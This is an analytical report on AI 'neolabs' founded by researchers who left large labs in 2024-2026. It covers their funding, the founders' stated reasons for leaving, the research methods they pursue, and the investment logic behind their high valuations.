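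Miles Wang left Harvard in March 2024 to join OpenAI, where he worked on reinforcement learning. In July 2026 the news site TechCrunch reported that he was leaving to found a drug-discovery company and was in talks to raise about $200 million at a $2 billion valuation, with the venture firm Lightspeed likely to lead. Several OpenAI researchers planned to join him. The company may look for new uses for approved drugs, or for drugs that failed in earlier trials. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) noted that Wang disputed both the figures and the description of the company without offering alternatives, so the $2 billion should not be counted in any total. Even as a rumour, the valuation is striking for someone who had spent little more than two years at OpenAI and had nothing like Sutskever's record.

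Two more companies started by former OpenAI executives are borderline neolabs. McGrew's Arda makes AI for factories, and the defence company Anduril already uses it. McGrew's stated aim, "a fully automated version of Shenzhen in West Texas", is more industrial than scientific. Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer, was seeking a valuation of at least $750 million for a start-up that applies AI to science, according to *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation of at least $750* (Sunil, 2026). Weil was best known at OpenAI for running products, so he is not a typical example of a researcher leaving to do research.

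### Meta

Yann LeCun spent 12 years at Meta and built its AI research organisation into one of the most respected in the world. In November 2025 he told Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that he was leaving. His new company, AMI Labs, started in Paris in January 2026.

LeCun had publicly disagreed with the industry's direction for years. According to Huxiu's summary of his view, he regards large language models as a kind of statistical illusion, impressive but not really intelligent. He prefers world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes, including in response to actions. In 2022, while still at Meta, he set out the design that AMI Labs is now using, so the disagreement alone cannot explain why he left three years later. The change was at Meta, which in 2025 reorganised its AI work around a new superintelligence group under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company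 Scale AI, and committed itself more firmly to the models LeCun thought were a dead end.

LeCun first hoped to raise €500 million. In March 2026 AMI Labs announced that it had raised €890 million ($1.03 billion) at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. This was Europe's largest seed round until Silver's company raised slightly more the following month. The investors bought nearly 23% of AMI Labs, about the same share as Silver sold of his company. They include Jeff Bezos's investment firm, Nvidia, Toyota, Samsung and the French state investment bank.

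He did not want to run the company, and said he was too disorganised and too old to manage people. Alexandre LeBrun, the founder of the medical AI company Nabla, became chief executive. Most of the other senior people came from Meta's research organisation, though the chief scientist, Saining Xie, came from Google DeepMind.

Recursive Superintelligence, which the former Meta researcher Yuandong Tian co-founded, completed its funding round in May 2026 and announced that it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, including the investment. Early press reports had the valuation right, as they did for Silver's company, but Miles Wang's dispute with TechCrunch is a reason not to trust such reports too much.

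### Anthropic and xAI

Behnam Neyshabur and several colleagues left Anthropic and founded Mirendil. The Information reported that they were in talks to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, with Kleiner Perkins and Andreessen Horowitz leading the round. The amount later rose to $200 million at about the same valuation. Andi Peng also left Anthropic and co-founded Humans&.

Eric Zelikman, the chief executive of Humans&, worked on the Grok models at xAI, which he left in 2025. His other co-founders are Yuchen He, also from xAI; Georges Harik, one of Google's first employees; and Noah Goodman, a Stanford professor. In January 2026 they announced a seed round of $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion. Zelikman thinks the large labs put too much effort into models that work alone for long periods, and he wants AI that helps people work together.

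Igor Babuschkin worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before helping Musk found xAI in 2023. He left in August 2025, registered his new company, River AI, in Nevada in April 2026 and announced $1.1 billion of funding for it that August. River AI has about 20 people, most of them from xAI and Tesla. It helps businesses adapt open-weight models and charges them for the computing they use, which makes it closer to an infrastructure company than to a neolab. Babuschkin argues that AI should belong to the people who use it rather than the laboratories that train it.

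### Alibaba

Lin Junyang was born in 1993 and studied English and then linguistics. He joined Alibaba's research academy in 2019 and by 32 was the youngest employee at his senior grade. He led the development of Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba lets others download and modify. Huxiu reports that developers have made more than 200,000 variants of the Qwen models and downloaded them over a billion times, and it ranks them first in the world among open models.

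He left in March 2026 and registered 语用科技 in Shanghai on 13 May. The name means "pragmatics technology", after the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context. By August the company had a valuation of about $2 billion but no product. The venture firms Gaorong and Sequoia China had each invested $100 million, and the internet company Tencent had invested $20 million.

Lin controls about 88% of the company, partly through two affiliated entities. At a valuation of $2 billion, the investors' $220 million buys 11%, so he controls almost all the remaining shares. Some of those may be set aside for future staff, but he controls the votes for now. LeCun and Silver each sold investors about twice as large a share of their companies. Lin's company lists its interests as digital agents, physical agents, frontier research and real products, which is too broad to show what he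 could not have done at Alibaba.

### The reasons the founders give

Founders talk far more about their new companies than about why they left their old ones, and the two are easy to confuse. The table separates founders' own statements from reports by others and from inference. It includes Silver, whose reasons are as well documented as Tworek's.

| Kind of reason | In the founder's own words | Reported by others or inferred |
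|---|---|---|
| Scientific disagreement | Tworek, LeCun, Silver | Tworek's dispute with OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Limits on compute | Tworek, about large labs in general | OpenAI employees, about long-term research there |
| Control over one's own work | Murati | Lin, from his 88% |
| What AI should be for | Zelikman, Babuschkin | none |
| Safety | Sutskever, as his new company's purpose | Sutskever, as his motive for leaving |
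| Money | none | former and current DeepMind staff, about departures in general |

Scientific disagreement is the motive with the best evidence. LeCun and Silver had argued for their approaches long before they had anything to sell, so they are unlikely to have invented the argument for investors. Sutskever may also have left over a scientific disagreement. He has said that the age of scaling is ending and that progress now needs new ideas, according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raises $5 billion from Nvidia*. But he said this in a 2025 interview, a year after he left, so it may reflect what he has learned since.

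No founder in the table has publicly complained of being personally refused compute. Tworek comes closest. In the interview that 许 summarised, he said that researchers at large labs needed approval for a team and a great deal of compute before they could test a new design at scale, and that many ideas never got that far. According to The Decoder, he also blames rigid divisions between teams and the constant pressure to have the best model. These are all complaints about control. Core Automation has far less compute than OpenAI, but Tworek decides how to use it.

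The same wish for independence probably explains more of the departures than the table suggests. Murati cited it, and Safe Superintelligence's promise to avoid management overhead and product cycles suggests that its founders disliked both at OpenAI. Wanting independence did not always mean wanting to run a company. LeCun gave up the top job, and Sutskever took it only after Gross had left.

Nobody in the table gives money as a reason for leaving, which is unsurprising and weak evidence that it didn't matter. Lin's 88% stake is worth nearly $1.8 billion on paper, even if some of it will go to staff, and that almost certainly matters to a founder. Tworek argues that high pay can also discourage risk, because researchers at large labs become afraid to jeopardize their jobs by trying anything unusual. The best evidence against money as the main motive is Sutskever's decision in 2025 to keep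 Safe Superintelligence independent when larger companies reportedly wanted to buy it.

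## The founders' case: research the large labs neglect

The founders who left over scientific disagreements make broadly the same argument. They say the large labs compete to build the best language models, mostly by adding compute and data and then refining the result for customers. A researcher who believes in a different method can study it there and publish the findings, but the labs give most of their chips and staff to their main models. A new company can devote its whole budget to the other method.

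Large labs can neglect promising research even if each one decides sensibly. Language models improve fairly smoothly with extra compute, so a manager can estimate how much the next ten thousand chips will help. No such estimate exists for an untested method. It also has to compete with models that thousands of engineers have tuned for years, so it may look worse in a small trial even if it would win at full scale. When rivals are only months apart, it is hard to justify giving a tenth of the compute to an unproven idea, and all the labs can end up making nearly the same bet. The founders take encouragement from OpenAI's early bet on larger transformers, which also looked doubtful before it worked.

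The founders' claim is about how large labs spend their budgets, so a single paper or demonstration from Google does not refute it. It also has to be tested separately for each method, because the neolabs are pursuing very different ones. The table follows Radical Ventures' grouping and adds Oak Lab, Mirendil and Discovery Loop.

| Method | Neolabs | Limit it is meant to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from experience | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection AI | language models depend on what people have written |
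| World models | AMI Labs, World Labs, Decart | text teaches little about the physical world |
| Continual learning | Core Automation, Adaption Labs, Oak Lab | models stop learning when training ends |
| Recursive self-improvement | Recursive Superintelligence, Inherent, Mirendil | people have to design each new model |
| Automated experiments | Discovery Loop | people run experiments slowly, one after another |
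| Diffusion | Inception Labs | models write one token at a time |
| Energy-based models | Logical Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes | models commit to the start of an answer before they have the rest |

### What a language model learns

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first phase of its training, it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make this loss as small as possible:

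$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to it. The loss is small when the model assigned high probability to what the writer wrote, whether or not the writer was right.

In post-training, the next phase, people often rate the model's answers, sometimes with just a thumbs up or down, and the developer makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Since pretraining uses text that people have written, both phases depend on what people know, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

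### Reinforcement learning from an agent's own experience

In reinforcement learning the model is an agent that acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulator. Training looks for the policy $\pi$, the rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\right]$$

The reward at each step is $r$, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. In each training cycle, the agent acts, the environment responds, and the algorithm compares the rewards that followed with those the agent expected. Actions that did better than expected become more likely. The formula contains no examples of correct behaviour, so it does not confine the agent to what people already know. In 2021 Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed that intelligence can be understood as serving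 the maximisation of reward.

An example shows how the two kinds of training differ. Suppose the records of a board game include 1,000 games that reached a certain position. Experts played move A in 900 of those games and won 50% of them. They played move B in the other 100 and won 60%.

A next-token predictor trained on these records as text reaches its lowest loss by giving A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If it plays in those proportions, it wins 51% of its games. Training it only on the winners' moves hardly helps, because the winners played A 450 times and B 60 times.

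A reward-driven agent ignores the records and tries both moves. It gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so its average reward approaches 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, assuming it plays the rest of the game as well as the experts did. It settles on B and wins 60% of its games. The records already contained the evidence that B was better, but the next-token loss has no term for winning.

Developers can also combine the two. A model that starts with the experts' habits plays B one time in ten, collects more reward when it does, and gradually shifts towards B. This works much less well for moves that people almost never make. In 2016 AlphaGo played such a move, the 37th of its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the commentators took it for a mistake. The program's model of human play gave the move a probability of about one in 10,000, so a learner that only sampled from that model would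 try it about once in 10,000 visits to the position. AlphaGo found it by searching ahead. Kahn noted that human raters might well have given the move a thumbs down, although it helped to win the game.

Silver concludes that a superintelligence should learn without human examples. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, partners at Sequoia, one of the company's lead investors, describe the plan as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. Their main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned Go purely by playing against itself. Its rating on the Elo scale, which measures players' strength, rose from about 3,700 to over 5,000, a gap at which the weaker player would win fewer than one game in a thousand.

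But DeepMind had also changed the program's design between the two versions. Its 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero included a fairer comparison, with a program of nearly the same design that had started by learning from human games. That program was rated only about 330 points lower and lost 89 of 100 games to AlphaGo Zero. Dropping the human games therefore seems to have helped, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the gain that Huang and Lin cite.

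Go is also unusually easy to start learning from scratch. Even random play produces a winner, so the agent gets a useful signal from its first game. Random strings of words almost never prove a theorem or cure a disease, so an agent that starts from nothing could wait practically forever for its first reward. Ineffable has to build simulated worlds with easy tasks that lead to hard ones, but nobody has yet shown that such a series can lead from basic movement to science.

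Silver and Sutton (2025) had proposed a less extreme programme in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Agents would operate in long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and act through sensors and software as well as text. Their rewards would be grounded, meaning they come from the results of an action. For example, a cake would be rated by someone who had eaten it rather than by an expert who had only read the recipe. People would still set the goals. If a user asked to get fitter, a second network could turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and change how much each counted if the user was unhappy with the results.

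That paper also allows a role for human examples. AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program, started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated around 100 million more through trial and error.

The large labs do not neglect reinforcement learning in general, since it is used to train "reasoning" language models, as The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* noted. Tworek led the first of these models at OpenAI. They earn rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems or for programs that pass tests, which is close to what Silver and Sutton mean by grounded reward. Silver and Sutton's examples of the new era, AlphaProof and the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, also come from established developers. Their graph of the share of the field's effort devoted to reinforcement learning over the years shows a deep dip in the era of language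 models, but it is a sketch without data.

Silver has a better case that the large labs neglect learning without human text. None has announced a general-purpose model that learns this way, and the older tools that Silver and Sutton want to revive, such as deliberate exploration and learning over very long periods, play a small part in today's products. But recent results count against the idea that a model which starts from human writing cannot get beyond it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which is built on language models, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Language models have since proved much harder results. Silver may still be right that learning from scratch goes further than starting from human writing.

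### World models

LeCun objects to text itself as the material for training. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he told an audience in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. In talks, he has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or some 115 terabytes in total. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Much of the visual data is repetitive, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, so bytes are a poor measure of what the child has learned. LeCun regards the repetition as an advantage, because a system can learn to predict only things that follow a pattern.

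People often mean different things by "world model". LeCun means something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to Fortune's *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, the founder of World Labs, means a model of space and time that captures how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from an angle no camera has recorded. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says the term has come to stand for everything today's AI lacks, according to an article carried by Huxiu.

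The same article opens with a glass falling off a table. A language model can complete a sentence about it with "breaks". A model that predicts video has to draw the shards, although nobody can predict where each will land, so it uses much of its computation on details that do not matter. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead predicts a compact summary of the scene, in which the glass is broken and on the floor.

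Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, give a simple version of the method. An encoder turns each video frame $o_t$ into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. A predictor takes $z_t$ and the agent's action $a_t$ and guesses the summary of the next frame, $\hat z_{t+1}$. Training makes the guess match what the encoder produces when the next frame arrives:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \lVert \hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

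A language model learns to predict tokens that people wrote, but here the model produces its own targets. It can therefore reach zero loss without learning anything useful if the encoder turns every frame into the same list of zeros, which the predictor can always match. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier versions of the method needed several delicate fixes to avoid it.

Maes and colleagues replaced the fixes with a single extra term in the loss. The term measures the summaries along 1,024 random directions and penalises the encoder unless the values along each one follow a bell curve, which identical summaries cannot do. By a standard theorem, if the values follow the right curve along every direction, the summaries as a whole have the intended spread.

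To plan, the system encodes the current scene and an image of the goal, then predicts where many random sequences of actions would lead. It keeps the sequences that end nearest to the goal and samples new ones similar to them. Its prediction errors build up the further ahead it looks, so it carries out only the first few actions before planning again. In a simulated task that involved pushing a block into position, it succeeded 18% more often than the closest earlier method. It planned up to 48 times faster than a system built on a large pretrained vision model. The model has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one GPU.

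These are good results on simple simulated tasks with a handful of objects. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) described the performance of earlier systems of this kind as "promising yet still limited". Meta's V-JEPA 2 went further and controlled real robot arms in tasks it had not been specifically trained for. It needed only a modest amount of robot data, but it had to search for a good sequence of actions each time it moved, as *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out. *LeWAM* (2026) addresses this with a model that learns to act and predict at the same time, so it can either move immediately or use its predictions to check several options.

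Some evidence also supports LeCun's preference for summaries over pixels. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) cites work which found that a video model's internal representation is useful for choosing actions because the model predicts the future, not because it redraws the picture. This supports his approach to robots and planning, but it does not show that a model which can predict how a glass will fall will be any good at law or mathematics. Mitchell considers the link to general intelligence unproven.

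The evidence against language models is mixed too. Huxiu describes a 2024 study in which a model trained on turn-by-turn taxi directions for New York gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour. The model had no usable map of the city. But it was trained on almost nothing except directions, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models that are also trained on maps, photographs and code.

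The large labs were already researching world models. Google DeepMind's Genie generates environments from a prompt, and its third version, announced in August 2025, lets users move through them in real time. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft by practising inside its own model of the game. Both systems generate images, which LeCun thinks is the wrong approach, but Meta funded his approach too. It released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025, five months before he told Zuckerberg he was leaving. His complaint fits Meta after its 2025 reorganisation much better than it fits the Meta of the previous decade, which let him develop the method he is now pitching to investors.

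### Continual learning

Developers normally stop changing a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. The model can use new facts from a conversation while it lasts, but loses them afterwards unless another program saves them as notes and adds them to later conversations.

Training a model further on new material alone can make it lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has a single weight, which should be 1 for an old task and 3 for a new one. Training on the new task moves the weight to 3, and the model gets worse at the old task. Training on both tasks moves it to 2, which is wrong for each. Real models have billions of weights and far more room for old and new skills together, but the loss for the new task doesn't show which weights the old skills need.

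Developers avoid the problem today by mixing old data with new and retraining in large, expensive batches. A continual learner would instead keep updating its weights while in use, each time it acts and observes the result. Tworek wants a new architecture for this at Core Automation. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton is aiming for a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

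Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. They start from what they call the "big world hypothesis", that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every model of it is an approximation the agent has to keep correcting. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence and described forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm regularly resets the parts of a network that contribute least, so that the network always has fresh capacity.

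Sutton's confidence seems premature. The research behind the algorithm mainly concerned loss of plasticity, in which a network that has learned many tasks becomes slower to learn new ones. A network that avoids this problem may still forget what it learned earlier. The big world hypothesis also poses a problem for Silver, Sutton's former student and co-author, who wants his agents to learn in simulated worlds. If no simulator is rich enough, those agents will have to go on learning in the real world.

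Noeri, founded by Stanford professors, has a more modest version. Its software studies a customer's work and changes the instructions, the tools and the choice of model for each step, and sometimes the models themselves. According to Dina, a person approves every change. The system improves with use and avoids most of the risk of forgetting because it usually leaves the models' weights unchanged.

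The charge of neglect is more justified for continual learning than for reinforcement learning or world models. Google researchers did publish Nested Learning, a design in which different parts of a model update at different speeds, in November 2025. But Radical still described frontier models in 2026 as frozen after training. The research has moved slowly into products for practical reasons. A model that changes every day is hard to test, and one that learns from its users could repeat one customer's secrets to another. A neolab with customers would face the same problems.

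Sutton left Keen, the small company of game programmer John Carmack, rather than a large lab. He had earlier worked at DeepMind's office in Alberta, which DeepMind closed in 2023.

### Recursive self-improvement

People still decide how a frontier model is designed, even when AI writes most of the code. Recursive Superintelligence, Inherent and Mirendil (the company of Neyshabur and his former Anthropic colleagues) want AI to make more of those decisions. As Radical describes the method, a model proposes changes to its own architecture or training, and the developer builds the useful ones into the next version.

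One round might begin with a proposal for a new way to connect a network's layers. The system writes the code, trains a small model with the change and another without it, and compares their scores. If the change helps, the system tests it on a larger model, because many improvements disappear at scale. The process is recursive because a better model should also be better at finding the next change.

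Whether this leads to rapid progress depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose the first round adds 10% to the system's original research ability. If every later gain is half the size of the one before, all the rounds together add only 20%. If every gain is a tenth larger than the one before, ten rounds add about 160%, and the total keeps growing. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer probably depends on the kind of research. For example, attempts to speed up code can be scored quickly and reliably, while a fair test of a new architecture may need an expensive training run.

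Large labs do work on this. DeepMind used reinforcement learning to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, which the newsletter writer onepercentrule says outperformed all those designed by people (*DeepMind built an AI that invents*). One network set the rule by which a population of agents learned, and training adjusted that rule so that the agents earned more reward. Silver worked on that project before he left. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training, which shortened the training by about 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this was a real but very small case of a model helping to build its successor.

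*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists recursive self-improvement as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with larger models and more data, new technical paradigms, and better coordination between agents. Genewein is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which published the essay. An essay costs far less than a training run, so it is weak evidence of how much the company spends on recursive self-improvement. But it is hard to argue that a large lab has overlooked the idea when its researchers are publishing essays about it and its systems are already doing it on a small scale.

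The founders could reply that a large lab will apply self-improvement mainly to the language models it already sells, and will not let the process lead to a very different design. That is plausible, but it is a much narrower claim than saying that large labs neglect self-improvement.

### The automated loop of experiments

Discovery Loop wants to automate the whole experimental cycle, which people work through slowly and mostly in sequence. The company plans to run thousands of experiments at once, using frontier AI models and large amounts of computing power. It plans to start with machine learning research, using its own technology as the first test case, and later hopes to work on medicines, cheaper solar energy and clean water.

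How much AI could speed up research depends on how much of the time is spent on the researcher's work. Suppose a researcher needs two days to prepare an experiment and interpret it, and the computer needs one day to run it. Ten experiments in a row take 30 days. If AI does the researcher's part in minutes, the series takes about ten days, so research goes three times as fast. Running a thousand experiments in parallel would let the system compare many more options at each step, but it would not shorten the series further if each step depends on the one before.

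Machine learning is a sensible place to start because the whole experiment runs on a computer and produces a numerical result. The company limits its claim to loops with "measurable outcomes", a description that fits its later goals much less well. A drug trial takes years however quickly AI designs it, and a cheap laboratory test may be a poor guide to whether the drug helps patients, in which case an automated system would efficiently optimise for the wrong measure.

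Dean wrote in December that the team had built its own version control, file storage, job scheduling and coding software within days of the launch. These tools let the team control how agents change code and where each experiment runs. The team has completed the 5,000 loops at a rate of about 42 a day since early August, or roughly one a day for each of its current 43 employees. Dean did not explain how large a loop is, so one could be a change to a few lines of code or a week-long training run.

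The claim of neglect is weakest for this method. Google already runs such a loop with AlphaEvolve. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round starts from the best versions. Google used AlphaEvolve to improve data-centre scheduling and recovered about 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Other companies are interested too. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026) suggested that scientific research might help them build better AI models.

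### Diffusion and energy-based models

Inception Labs is developing language models based on diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Most language models write one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a block of noise or blanks and improves the whole block over several passes. If a block of 100 tokens needs ten passes, the model runs ten times instead of 100, although each pass involves more work. According to Radical, the method should produce answers much faster. Google DeepMind showed an experimental diffusion language model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025, so the large labs know about the method, but they have kept their main products on the older one.

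An energy-based model learns a function $E(x, y)$ that gives a low score when an answer $y$ fits a problem $x$. It then searches for the answer with the lowest score, so it does not write from left to right either. For a sudoku, a completed grid that breaks no rules would score lowest. This approach suits problems where all parts of an answer have to agree with each other. The search is difficult because there are vastly more possible answers than the model can check, and a poorly trained function may give nonsense a low score.

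Radical names Logical Intelligence and Flapping Airplanes as examples. Energy-based models are a fair case of an approach that gets little of the funding, since no large lab has built its main language model as one. They are also among the least proven approaches on the list.

### A neglected idea or a rejected one

A large lab may give a method little compute because it has already tried it. DeepMind spent most of a decade on agents that learned in games and simulators, and Silver and Sutton accept that those agents never made the step to open-ended, real-world problems. The field moved to language models, which handled a far wider range of tasks. The founders think it abandoned a good idea too early, but people at DeepMind could just as well have seen the move as a sensible response to the evidence.

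The founders can reasonably answer that an agent that was hopeless in 2018 may work with today's chips and software. The method that was ahead when the extra compute arrived is probably not always the best use of it. This supports trying the old ideas again, but it does not show that any particular one deserves a billion dollars.

Public evidence cannot show how much of the large labs' resources each method gets. The labs publish papers and demonstrations but not how they divide their compute between projects, and researchers who lost an internal argument are not neutral sources on it. The best independent support for the founders' case is still the Financial Times report that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, but it covers only one company.

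Dean makes a more cautious case than LeCun or Silver, one that does not depend on Google having neglected any research. Soon after he announced his departure, he spoke at Stanford with the computer scientist Dawn Song. According to Huxiu's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026) ("Jeff Dean's first appearance after leaving Google"), he said that large technology companies are better placed to build infrastructure and pay for long-term research. A small team, he said, can concentrate on one goal, avoid the work of coordinating a large organisation, and now rent excellent computing from a cloud provider. He thinks the industry needs both large companies and small teams.

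## The investors' case for paying before there is a product, and the sceptics' answer

Venture investors have usually avoided companies that need years of costly research before they can sell anything. Leonis Capital, the small venture firm that counted 119 neolabs, argues that language models changed this, because a laboratory that makes a real advance can now turn it into a paid product within months. Research-heavy companies in other fields have often needed a decade.

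OpenAI is the obvious example. In *The Virgin Unicorns*, a sceptical column about neolabs, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni concedes that OpenAI had only research to show for its first seven years, then built more than $10 billion of revenue in the next three. Investors now reportedly value it at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

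Investors don't expect most neolabs to repeat this. Radical Ventures says that most will never reach the frontier, but that one success could justify everything a fund spent on the others. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 laboratories. If 19 fail completely and one returns 60 times its $10 million, the fund turns $200 million into $600 million.

Venture profits have long been concentrated among a few investors. The investment bank Rothschild & Co cites a ranking of some 13,000 venture capitalists over 30 years, in which 5% made about 90% of the profits. Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz came top, and both now back neolabs. But the other 95% shared about a tenth of the profits, so the pattern only helps those who invest in the winner at a sensible price.

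Sceptics doubt that today's valuations are sensible. A senior venture capitalist told the Financial Times that "the market is investing as if all these companies are outliers" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025). Etzioni listed 12 laboratories that had no product on general sale and a combined valuation of about $127 billion. He reasoned that early-stage investors aim for ten times their money, so if 11 fail, the last must be worth about $1.3 trillion. That is roughly OpenAI's reported valuation.

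Etzioni's target is probably too high. Investors hope for ten times their money from a single company because they expect most of the others to fail, and a fund that triples its money overall is doing well. For investors to triple their money across all 12 companies, a single winner would need to be worth about $380 billion, less than a third of OpenAI's valuation. But Etzioni leaves out the shares that the winner would sell to later investors, which would raise both figures. The bet could pay off, but only if at least one of the 12 becomes one of the most valuable companies in the world.

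### Paying for people

Leonis estimates that probably only a few thousand people worldwide could credibly lead a training run close to the frontier. Spending more money can't quickly increase their number, though it can buy more chips. When one of them believes in an idea more strongly than their employer does, outside investors can fund the research directly.

According to Huxiu, investors in the youngest of these companies can finish a round within a month or two because there are no sales or users to examine, so they check the founder's record instead. Recursive Superintelligence had fewer than 30 people when its valuation reached $4.65 billion, or more than $150 million per person.

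"A few thousand" is a rough guess, and a shortage of top researchers cannot explain every deal. Ben Spector was a PhD student at Stanford when he pitched Flapping Airplanes. He had no product idea and no plan to make money soon, according to the press report that The Lowdown Blog (2026) reposted, yet venture firms rushed to back him. They were betting on his promise, since a PhD student is unlikely to have led work near the frontier.

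A strong team may also keep some value if the research fails. Likomanova, Radical's head of talent recruitment, writes in *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze* that a growing number of investors treat elite researchers as an "asset class", because a larger company will probably want to take on the team whatever happens to its ideas. Early-stage investors used to regard such deals as failures. She argues that they matter more now because funding rounds are so large that limiting losses has become part of an investor's work.

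Leonis cites the acquihires of 2024 and a more ordinary sale as evidence. In May 2026 the German software company SAP agreed to buy Prior Labs, which makes models for data in tables, such as company accounts. In *The Neolab Wild West*, an essay by partners and staff of the venture firm NEA, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) report that SAP committed more than €1 billion. They say SAP bought the team, despite having its own AI researchers, because general language models are not good enough at this kind of data. The €1 billion did not necessarily all go to Prior Labs' shareholders.

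The prospect of a sale gives the least protection to investors who have put in the most money. A buyer pays for the people and their work, and raising a company's valuation from $1 billion to $32 billion doesn't make its team of 50 people 30 times as useful. Venture investors are usually entitled to be repaid before founders and staff get anything. Even so, a $1 billion sale would repay only a third of the $3 billion that Etzioni lists for Safe Superintelligence, or an eighth of the $8 billion total if Nvidia's reported $5 billion is included.

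Radical's middle scenario, between great success and collapse, is a takeover of the team. Radical acknowledges that few likely buyers are left, that regulators are looking harder at acquihires, and that some deals leave the original investors with little. In its worst scenario, staff leave for employers who pay ten times as much.

Researchers can also leave a laboratory before it is sold, and investors cannot stop them. *AI Is Going Back to the Lab*, an article on the technology site Techstrong, reported that well-known researchers had already left new laboratories for large technology companies and that this had rattled investors. A team is worth buying because its members' skills are scarce, but for the same reason they get better offers elsewhere.

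### A high valuation as a recruiting tool

A high valuation helps founders recruit. According to Leonis, a senior researcher at OpenAI or DeepMind may be offered tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to stay. A neolab can rarely match that in cash, so it offers shares, and a higher valuation makes each share look more valuable.

Suppose a laboratory wants to match a researcher's $50 million offer with shares. At a valuation of $1 billion, it has to give the researcher 5% of the company, and ten such hires would take half of it. At $5 billion, it would give up 1% for one hire and 10% for ten. The higher valuation lets the laboratory hire a much stronger team to work on the same ideas.

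The new staff may then help to justify the valuation that attracted them, since investors have some reason to pay more for a laboratory that can hire better people. But the reasoning becomes circular when the main evidence for the next price rise is the last one, and Leonis says that investors use the speed at which a valuation has risen as one of their signals.

A high valuation also carries a risk for employees. They usually cannot sell shares in a private company freely, and if investors value the company at $2 billion in the next round, the $50 million package is worth $20 million at best. Employees who join at a high valuation have less to gain if the company succeeds. A cautious researcher might prefer a smaller package at a company with a lower valuation, or stay in their current job.

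### What today's investors could earn

Leonis compares two laboratories that both end up worth $100 billion. One is valued at $32 billion today, the same as Safe Superintelligence's last known valuation, and must raise another $15 billion before it can sell anything. The other is valued at $1 billion and needs only $0.3 billion more. Leonis calculates that someone who invests today would make about 2.5 times their money on the first and about 87 times on the second.

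The calculation has to allow for dilution. When a company sells new shares, the existing shareholders keep theirs, but those shares become a smaller part of the whole. Call today's valuation $V$, the money still to raise $C$ and the final value $E$. If new investors pay at a valuation of $2V$, the company is worth $2V + C$ once it has their money, and the earlier shareholders own $2V/(2V + C)$ of it. Their return is therefore:

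$$\text{multiple} = \frac{E}{V} \times \frac{2V}{2V + C}$$

This gives a return of about 2.5 times (100/32 × 64/79) for the expensive laboratory and about 87 times (100/1 × 2/2.3) for the cheap one. The assumption that the new money comes in at twice today's valuation is inferred from Leonis's results, which fit it closely. If the laboratories raised the money at today's valuation instead, the returns would be about 2.1 and 77 times.

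| | Expensive laboratory | Cheap laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation today | $32 billion | $1 billion |
| Money still to raise | $15 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Part of the company today's shareholders keep | 81% | 87% |
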